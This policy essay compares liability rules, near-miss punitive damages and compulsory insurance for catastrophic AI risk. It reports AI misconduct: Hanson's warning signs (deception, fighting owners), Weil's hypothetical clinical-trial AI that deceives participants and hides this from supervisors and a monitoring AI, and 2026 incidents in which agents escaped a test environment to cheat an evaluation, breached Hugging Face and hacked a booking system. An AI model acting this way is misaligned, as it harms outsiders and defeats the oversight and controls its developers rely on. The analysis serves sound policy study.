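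Suppose a developer has $1 billion and must repay $3 billion of debt next year. A limited release of a tested model would certainly earn $1.5 billion, which would leave the company $500 million short and the owners with nothing. An untested release of a more powerful model has a one-in-five chance of earning $5 billion, which would leave the owners with $3 billion after the debt, and otherwise earns nothing. The untested release earns only $1 billion on average, but the owners receive an average of $600 million from it, so they choose it.

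Suppose the untested release also carries a separate 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners' expected gain falls by only $60 million, because in most cases they would have lost the company already. Increasing the damages to $100 billion would not change their decision.

A financially healthy developer has more reason to be cautious, since bankruptcy would cost its owners years of future profits. Trout warns that competition and financial trouble can reinforce each other when companies bet everything on a risky product to eliminate their rivals. But companies facing ruin do not always take bigger risks. *Growing Out of Trouble?* found that companies facing liability for newly identified workplace carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak. Such purchases spread a company's risks but do not make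 the original workplace safer.

The prospect of a government rescue weakens deterrence in a similar way. Governments struggle to make a credible promise not to rescue a company they consider vital. Trout says that American administrations of both parties increasingly see frontier AI as critical to the economy and national security, so developers might expect help after a disaster. Suppose a developer with $10 billion believes there is a 50% chance that the government would protect its owners from the cost of a $10 billion disaster. The package, which costs $40 million, is then worth $30 million to the developer instead of $60 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

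If the government pays victims only after the developer has lost everything, the owners have as much reason to take care as they would without that help. Their incentive weakens if the government rescues them or pays costs that it could have recovered from the company. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that this kind of help was quite limited there, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services. A major AI disaster might also lead to harsh regulation instead of a rescue, which would give developers more reason to avoid a disaster.

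### Minimum assets, bonds and parent liability

The simplest fix is to allow only companies with enough assets to release the most dangerous models. A minimum of $6.7 billion in assets would exclude every developer too poor to have a reason to buy the $40 million package, but it would also exclude some that should operate.

Shavell illustrates this cost with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 15 from it and should take part, while others would gain only 5 and should not. Requiring everyone to have assets of 50 keeps out the people who would gain 5, because their expected liability would now cancel their gain. But the rule also shuts out people who would gain 15 but own less than 50. Shavell finds that, because of such losses, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

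Trout adds that the rule could increase the pressure on struggling companies, since they would have to close if they fell below the minimum. A developer just above the minimum might have more reason to gamble. The rule would also do little about trillion-dollar harms, because no company could meet a minimum large enough to cover them.

Bonds can work, as they did in Texas, if they are large enough. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) gives the minimum federal bond as $150,000 for an operator's wells on one lease, or $500,000 for all its wells in a state. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER, so even the larger bond would cover at most 25 wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that find it cheaper to give up their bonds and enter bankruptcy than to plug their wells. One of them, Remnant, took over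 several hundred old wells in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

AI bonds would be harder to design. Officials know roughly what it costs to plug a well and can check when a company has done it, so they know how much to demand and when to return the money. The worst damage a model could do is much harder to estimate. If a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals could misuse them years later, so officials would have no clear point at which to return the bond.

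A bond large enough to encourage precautions could also cost far more than the precautions themselves. If a developer had to set aside $6.7 billion in cash that could have earned five percentage points more elsewhere, the bond would cost it about $333 million a year. Officials could instead require the $40 million package of precautions. Buying an insurer's promise might be cheaper than depositing cash, but the bond's effect would then depend on how well the insurer judged the risk.

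Holding parent companies liable does not require anyone to set money aside in advance. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and if a court could reach Alphabet's assets, hundreds of billions of dollars would be available to pay damages. Shavell expects this kind of liability to reduce risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Alphabet could insist that DeepMind test a model before releasing it. An outside investor with a small stake might have little influence over testing, and might respond to liability by investing less.

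Lawmakers could also keep the original developer liable after it sold or licensed a model. That would stop it from escaping responsibility as some oil companies do by selling old wells. But the rule would help only if the original developer could pay, and it would not make a start-up's own model any safer.

Shavell's list of remedies for the judgment-proof problem also includes direct safety rules. A government can require testing before release however little the developer owns, and the rule can cover harms that no company could pay for. He notes that the rule's effectiveness is limited by the regulator's knowledge of which precautions work, and that a developer that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may release too many risky models. Combining the rule with strict liability would make the developer pay for at least part of that harm, up to the value of its assets.

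## Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses because some catastrophes would cost more than a developer can pay. After a smaller accident, a court would make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. If this worked, strict liability could deter risks that would otherwise need direct rules such as a testing mandate.

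### Hanson's version

A precursor to the idea is *Foom Liability*, a short proposal by the economist Robin Hanson (2023). "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low. Many things have to go wrong together for this to happen, so he expects many near misses for every disaster. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but lack the ability to do much damage. Owners with a strong reason to avoid near misses would also work to avoid the disaster.

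Hanson combined strict liability and compulsory insurance with a formula for damages:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. If M is $1 million, F is 3 and the harm is $4 million, the owners pay $5 million when no signs contributed, $405 million when four did, and about $33 billion when all eight did.

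Weil's paper cites Hanson, and Weil compared the two schemes in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He said Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary because it gives all eight signs equal weight and many of them are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counted. Weil would rather have the jury estimate the catastrophic risk itself, whereas Hanson's formula doesn't require anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe was. Filan suggested finding a simple rule that roughly matched Weil's results. Weil agreed that a legislature could write one into law, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to design it yet.

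### The clinical trial

Weil illustrates his scheme with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system monitoring it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and its deployers were lucky to discover the flaw through a clinical trial. A system with the same flaw and more ambitious goals might have hidden it until it could do far more damage.

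Suppose 100 participants each lose $100,000, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Some injuries reveal more about the catastrophic risk than others. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one claimant's share, S:

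S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, $2 billion in the example. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages and CT is the total for all claimants, so each participant's share in the example is 1%. EP measures how much preventing the claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

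If half the losses came from the system's deception (EP of 1) and half from an ordinary arithmetic error in the doses (EP of 0.2), the deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion and the other participants about $333 million. The weighting assigns most of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

### How often near misses happen

A $2 billion award matches the risk only if every deployment of a system this dangerous causes an accident that reveals the danger. Suppose only one such deployment in ten causes an accident like the one in the clinical trial. The developer then expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs the public $2 billion on average, so it would not spend $500 million on safeguards that removed the risk completely. To make the developer face the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion when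 an accident does occur, or $200 million to each participant.

In earlier work on punitive damages, Polinsky and Shavell derived the general rule that when injurers sometimes escape suit, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. An injurer who does $100,000 of harm and pays one time in four should owe $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. Under Weil's scheme, all damages for catastrophic risk are collected in near-miss cases, so the award should equal the expected catastrophic harm divided by the probability of a near miss.

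Weil is unclear whether his formula includes this adjustment. He defines CT as the total compensable harm to be *expected* from the defendant's conduct. If one deployment in ten does $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million, each participant's share rises to 10%, and the awards come to $20 billion. But he also says that estimating CT means estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million, the awards come to $2 billion, and the defendant is charged for only a tenth of the risk. A statute based on his formula would need to use expected harm.

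With that definition, the award grows quickly as near misses become rarer:

| Chance that the deployment causes a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Total award needed | Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $2 billion | 200 to 1 |
| 20% | 100 | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 50 | $20 billion | 2,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 5 | $200 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

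A developer's limited assets therefore become a problem again. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, the damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. At that limit, punitive damages could fully cover a $10 trillion catastrophe in the first case, but only a $100 billion one in the second.

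Human extinction is far beyond this range. At the $10 million per life that US regulatory agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Near misses would have to be 8 million times as common as extinctions to keep each award within $10 billion. A developer that could lose everything after a near miss would still have more reason to be cautious than one that owed only compensation. But it would pay for only a small fraction of the risk, and Weil wants developers to pay for all of it.

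### Legal limits

The traditional requirement of malice or recklessness would rule out punitive damages in most near-miss cases. Weil describes recklessness as roughly gross negligence, or conduct that even an ordinary careless person would avoid. Under that requirement, a developer that followed every known safety practice before the clinical trial would owe only compensation.

Weil replies that this requirement doesn't suit the goal of deterring harm, since compensation can be too small to deter even when the defendant has behaved reasonably. State courts and legislatures can both change the rule, but he does not expect courts to do so. Courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, whom he calls "much more prestigious people than I am". Many people also think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and there may be nothing to disapprove of in a strict liability case.

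Legislatures could remove the malice requirement, but the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), the Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. The clinical trial award has a ratio of 200 to 1 even without the adjustment for rare near misses. At 9 to 1, the participants could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages. If one deployment in ten led to a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for its $2 billion risk.

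Weil notes that some precedents allow much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the company it had tried to cheat brought the claim. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the clinical trial case. Stier's *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* explains that under the Court's more recent decisions each claimant may receive only their own share of the total punitive damages, since other victims can sue for theirs. Weil's formula divides the award among the claimants, but the award includes money for risks to everyone else.

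The Court justifies its limits partly on the ground that people should have fair notice of how severely a state may punish them. A statute that announced near-miss damages in advance might satisfy this concern, as Weil suggests, but no court has decided the question, and a developer facing a $2 billion award would raise it.

Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the scheme would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way and require a change across all of tort law. A statute limited to AI would avoid that wider change and could also deal with the windfall to claimants, who would receive 200 times their losses. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the money could go to an AI safety fund, and Hanson also wanted some of it to go to a much wider group than the victims.

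### What the jury would have to estimate

The jury decides how high a reasonable person would have estimated the catastrophic risk to be when the developer trained or deployed the system. That person would know what the developer knew or should have known, so a developer that skipped an obvious test could not rely on its ignorance. The jury should not raise its estimate just because an accident has happened, although the way the system failed may help show what the developer should have known.

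Weil suggests that experts could use model evaluations to estimate the risk. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it. If there were a 10% chance that the system could carry out a trillion-dollar cyberattack, and a 2% chance that it would if it could, the combined risk would be 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, because the experts will have missed some.

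Dangerous capability tests are the main way to estimate what a system can do, so Weil's scheme needs the same tests that a mandate would require. Under his scheme, though, experts might run them only after someone had been hurt.

Small changes in these probabilities greatly change the award. If the jury puts the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award falls from $2 billion to $200 million, and at 2% it rises to $20 billion. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than this. Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, vary widely and ignore much of the available information.

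Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate in each case. If they err equally in both directions, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. This holds only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose nine juries in ten would find no catastrophic risk and award nothing, while the tenth would find a 2% risk and award $20 billion. The average award would be the correct $2 billion, but a developer with $4 billion would lose only $400 million on average.

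He also argues that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, and that juries are better placed to make it than regulators. A jury decides after a particular system has failed and hears experts from both sides, whereas a regulator has to decide earlier and must also know what to do about the risk. This is a good reply to people who want detailed rules with high compliance costs.

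A regulator deciding whether to require a cheap test, however, needs a much less precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a $5 million test would lead the developer to halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, at little further cost. The test is worth requiring if the risk is 0.2%, and even if it is 0.002%, because the test would still prevent $10 million of expected harm. Over that range, the jury's award would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. The regulator could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of 100 and still make the right decision about the test.

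Trout doubts that large awards would make systems much safer. Developers would face uncertain damages for a risk only loosely connected to the accident, and might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety work. In the clinical trial case, a $100 million legal team that halved the $2 billion award would save the developer a net $900 million. He prefers a mandatory government scheme in which developers pay for the risk in advance.

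### Catastrophes that come without a warning

Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly unless developers believe that a dangerous system would probably cause a near miss before it caused a catastrophe. In principle, the scheme could work without any near misses occurring, because developers might take enough care to avoid them all.

Filan worried that the most capable systems would either be safe or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some would try to take control and fail, harming people along the way. Others might care only about a narrow or short-term goal and would not mind being caught after achieving it. He accepts that some dangers may have no near misses and would need other policies. Trout is more doubtful and thinks suitable smaller harms might be hard to find.

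Punitive damages for a near miss also require an injured person who can sue. Suppose a man uses a model to grow a dangerous virus, and the police arrest him before anyone falls ill. Nobody has a loss to claim for, so a court has no award to add punitive damages to, and the next person who tries may succeed. A dangerous capability test could have found this capability without an attack.

Developers might also prevent the near misses that reveal a risk of catastrophe without reducing that risk. In the example with one near miss in ten deployments, suppose the developer could spend $50 million to reduce the chance of a near miss to 1% without changing the 0.2% risk of catastrophe. If the award stayed at $20 billion, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. The public would face the same risk of catastrophe, with a much smaller chance of a warning.

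With CT as expected harm, Weil's formula would raise the award to $200 billion, which the developer could not pay. If the developer prevented every small accident, there would be no claimants. Weil recognises that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risk, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. Whether they do probably depends on the danger. Teaching a system not to lie to trial participants might make it more honest in general, or only better at judging when people will catch it lying.

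### The agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the near misses Weil had in mind. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. This model had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, and no human told it to attack anyone.

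*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, by the law professor Keith Porcaro (2026), counted at least four breaches by the end of July. That same month, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a government evaluation. Agents have also caused trouble in ordinary use. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

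The compensable losses seem to have been small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. Porcaro calls the stolen data "fairly benign", because it consisted of answers to a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face could claim the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems, and customers might have claims if the breach had exposed their data. The person who lost a place in the fitness class could claim little more than the price of the class.

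Strict liability might not cover even these losses. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but he notes that they have usually reserved that label for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft.

A jury applying Weil's scheme to the Hugging Face breach would have to estimate how likely OpenAI's decisions were to cause a catastrophe too large to pay for. That would depend on whether the models could have shut down something like a power grid, whether they might have done so while trying to cheat on a test, and whether anyone would have stopped them in time. The jury would also have to judge whether precautions that would have protected Hugging Face would have reduced those larger dangers too. Better isolation and monitoring probably would have, so EP should be high.

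Suppose Hugging Face's losses came to $5 million. If the jury found a 1 in 100,000 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $10 million in punitive damages. If it found a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would add $1 billion, or 200 times the loss. A limit of nine times the loss would cap punitive damages at $45 million, so OpenAI would pay the same whether the jury found a risk of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20.

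Recklessness might be easier to show here than in the clinical trial. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

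TechSpot reports that Clément Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, called for two concessions from OpenAI instead of taking legal action. He asked for full records of what the agents had done and, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, $100 million worth of computing power.

The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on California's computer crime law and aims to prevent further attacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). The suit also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

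The victim of a small loss may prefer to negotiate rather than sue, so a near miss may never produce the damages claim that Weil's scheme needs. A possible $1 billion award would make suing far more attractive, but it would also give OpenAI a strong reason to settle before a jury could estimate the risk.

Near-miss damages could also make companies less open about their accidents. OpenAI published a long account of the breach and called it a "warning shot", and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day. If damages depended on how much worse the accident could have been, the phrase "warning shot" would be valuable evidence for a claimant, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against using it.

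The breach happened during a test of the models' hacking ability. Developers could avoid near-miss damages for such an accident by containing their tests better or by running fewer dangerous tests. A testing mandate would rule out the second option. Even without a damages award, OpenAI says it has already tightened the isolation of its tests, increased its monitoring and delayed some training.

The incidents support Weil's expectation that AI agents acting on their own will cause small harms before large ones. They are much weaker evidence about misuse, since the first sign that a model can help make a pathogen could be an outbreak. Even with the agents, the earliest warning came weeks before the breach, in May, when OpenAI's team saw behaviour that had not yet injured any outsider. No one could sue over it, but a rule requiring developers to investigate and report such behaviour could have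 applied immediately.

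## Whether insurers would do the testing

Weil proposes near-miss damages for harms too large to insure. For smaller harms, he would require developers to buy liability insurance. A company can escape most of a judgment by going bankrupt, but it has to pay its premium before anything goes wrong. The insurer also sets the premium based on its own view of the danger, so an overconfident founder can't ignore the danger.

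### How the scheme would work

On AXRP, Weil presented compulsory insurance as an alternative to having officials grant or refuse a licence. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover its developer must carry. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes this requirement as growing with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers might rely on safety evaluations to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy could not deploy the model. Weil thinks buying cover against the worst outcomes is a good test of whether a model's benefits exceed its expected costs.

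In the earlier example, a developer with $4 billion had too little to lose from a $10 billion disaster to justify spending $40 million on a package of tests and safeguards. Suppose the law makes that developer insure the full $10 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Buying the package would then cut the premium from $100 million to $40 million, leaving the developer $20 million better off after the cost of the package.

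The regulator can't set the amount of cover without knowing what the model can do, so someone must measure its capabilities before any insurer gets involved. The insurer then has its own reason to ask for tests. In the earlier testing example, where one model in ten was dangerous, a fair premium for an untested model would be $100 million. A developer that had avoided testing would pay that premium, while one with a clean result would show it to the insurer and pay far less.

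However, a liability insurer pays only for claims that succeed. If victims would struggle to prove their case without a test record, skipping the test can save the insurer and developer money, just as it can for an uninsured developer. An insurer competing for customers would then have no reason to demand the test. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a Californian working group on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. Liability that victims can't prove would give insurers little more reason to demand tests than no liability.

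### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An uninsured developer with $10 billion would buy the $40 million package to protect its own money. If it had full cover at a fixed premium, the package would save it nothing, so it would skip it, and the chance of disaster would rise from 0.4% to 1%.

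Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs the carelessness that insurance causes against what insurers do to prevent losses. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, require customers to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover those that don't meet a safety standard. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness. It can help most where companies already take too little care. Trout believes AI developers do, because of racing, overconfidence and limited assets.

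Insurers make more effort for a few large companies than for many small customers, since each inspection protects more of their money. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers also have more reason to study a danger in advance when losses are rare and very large, because learning from a series of claims would cost them too much. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

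The type of insurer matters too. A mutual is owned by its customers, so they benefit directly when it prevents losses, and they have a reason to watch one another. An insurer that dominates its market can invest in safety research without worrying that rivals will copy the results. But Trout's worry that insurers may resist safety improvements under negligence applies especially to a dominant insurer, which could keep claims low by making sure that everyone met a modest standard. Strict liability removes this incentive to settle for a modest standard.

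Insurers do worse with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos diseases did, and with losses that criminals cause deliberately. The second group includes misuse of a model to make a weapon, which is one of the main dangers that capability tests are meant to detect.

### A narrow mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If it required many AI companies to insure against all kinds of harm up to about $100 million, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own, which would not provide an independent assessment of their risks.

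He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry cover, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that is not a captive, with no exclusions for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. His conversations with insurers suggest that they would sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they did not, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would charge more.

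Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, reports that he finished this research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

A $2 billion policy would help, but it is small compared with the possible harms. Without it, a developer facing a possible $10 billion judgment needs about $6.7 billion of its own before the $40 million package is worth buying. If an insurer had another $2 billion at stake and priced the risk accurately, the developer would need about $4.7 billion. For the $5 million test, the threshold would fall from about $2.8 billion to $800 million. The policy would lead some start-ups to test, but many would still decline costlier precautions unless the insurer insisted on them. A company as rich as Alphabet could already pay the judgment, so the main benefit there would be independent scrutiny.

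### What insurers did for nuclear safety

Nuclear power is the main precedent for this kind of scheme. In the industry's early years, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not insure them. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required the companies to carry insurance, capped their liability and made the government the last source of payment. The Act also directed claims to a single responsible party.

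The cover has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, owners contribute an equal share of the excess for each large reactor in the country. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor, which comes to about $15 billion for the 95 reactors covered. The industry's liability is capped at the total from both layers, which the American Nuclear Society puts at about $16.1 billion per incident.

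This arrangement spreads the cost so widely that an owner pays little for its own accident. If a reactor caused $10 billion in damage, private insurance would pay $500 million, and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the failed reactor would lose its plant but pay only about 1% of the damage to the public. Because every other owner would pay the same amount per reactor, they all have a reason to care about safety at the industry's worst operator.

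Shared liability did not by itself lead nuclear plant owners to police themselves. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but owners pay into it only after an accident. Trout notes that they created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective body to police themselves until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant already had liability cover from a pool of private insurers, now called American Nuclear Insurers, but this had not prevented the accident.

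The owners then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, shares good practices and gives each operator a report card. A company must belong to the institute to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but in one case, after a company ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

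The private pool also employs nuclear engineers, who inspect reactors and assign ratings that can raise an owner's premium. These ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the institute's safety index, which suggests that they reflect real differences in safety.

Insurers also judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe with little data, although reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

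*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold since Three Mile Island, and credits insurers with much of the improvement. But the nuclear industry never tried insurance as a replacement for required safety checks. Federal inspectors monitored the same plants throughout and could revoke an operator's licence, so nobody can say how much insurers would have achieved alone.

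### Whether AI should copy the nuclear scheme

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed a similar system for AI. Developers would be solely and strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, so victims would not have to sort out the roles of customers and suppliers. The law would require insurance and cap what developers owed. He argues that a cap would keep premiums affordable and reduce safety only slightly if it were set well above what a developer could pay. He thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. He does not claim that the system could fully replace regulation.

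How much a cap reduces safety depends on the precaution. Cheap precautions would still save the developer and insurer more than they cost. But the $3 billion delay considered earlier would be worth $6 billion to the public and only $1.2 billion to a developer and insurer that could together owe no more than $200 billion, so they would refuse it.

Under a nuclear-style cap, nobody in the industry pays for harms above the insurable limit, whereas Weil's scheme counts them towards punitive damages after a near miss. He would begin with a low limit, then raise it to $100 billion, for example, if a developer proved that it could buy that much cover. He also told AXRP that any new regulatory law should state explicitly that it does not displace tort liability; a cap, by contrast, removes part of that liability. His objection to a cap is strongest for precautions that are worthwhile only because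 of the largest disasters. But near-miss damages would also be hard to apply to those harms, since a developer could rarely pay the awards.

Victims would also find it harder to prove that an AI model caused their harm than that a nuclear reactor did. Reddy, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, points out that harm from a reactor failure is easy to trace to its source. If a model helped with only one of several steps towards a biological attack, the victims might be unable to prove the link, and the insurer would owe nothing.

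### What happened with cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think computer security is a better guide than nuclear power. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, the hope was that insurers would use their claims records to find out which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The hope was also that insurers could update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could write rules.

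The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly did not learn which defences worked, because companies hid many attacks and attackers changed their methods. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

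*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why insurers did not inspect their customers more closely. Brokers and customers wanted quick, undemanding assessments, and an insurer that asked for more could lose business to a rival. Insurers also supplied lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack, and these lawyers sometimes discouraged anyone from recording which defences had failed, in case a claimant obtained the record. As a result, insurers lost information they needed to prevent the next attack. An AI developer's insurer could have the same reason to want bad test results left unrecorded.

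Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring protections such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with helping to make that protection standard. Trout adds that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, claims came to only about 32% of premiums. He blames the later ransomware losses largely on the pandemic, although Schwarcz and Wolff say the jump began in 2019, before the pandemic.

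Insurers' profits are evidence that they charged enough in total, but not that they made customers safer. Cyber insurers also protected themselves by excluding many catastrophes. Trout argues that even crude premiums can discourage risky activity, because larger operations pay more. But crude premiums can also discourage the wrong projects. Suppose every developer of a certain size pays $100 million for full cover, whatever precautions it takes. A model that would earn $90 million is worth releasing with the $40 million package, since its total cost to society would then be $80 million, but the premium makes the release unprofitable. A developer whose model would earn $150 million would release it without the package, because buying the package wouldn't lower the premium.

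AI insurers could do better than this because they can test the product directly. Trout points out that attacking a live AI system to find its weaknesses is cheap, whereas nobody can safely stress-test a working reactor that way. The insurer would still need people who know how to test the model, and access to it before release. A specialised mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, though this would make it somewhat less independent. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require tests, audits and reports of harm now rather than wait for such insurers to appear, partly because the government took until 2022 to pass a law requiring reports of major cyber incidents.

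### When insurers refuse

The scheme also needs insurers willing to sell the cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional criteria for an insurable risk, which include random losses, a limit on their size, and a premium that both sides can accept. AI catastrophes meet few of these. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not use premiums from unaffected customers to cover the losses of the rest.

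In September 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff observed that some insurers were already looking to exclude AI risks from their policies. By January 2026, according to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they needed, even for harms far smaller than a catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS concludes that insurers are now regulating AI "by withdrawal", refusing cover instead of setting standards that a company could meet.

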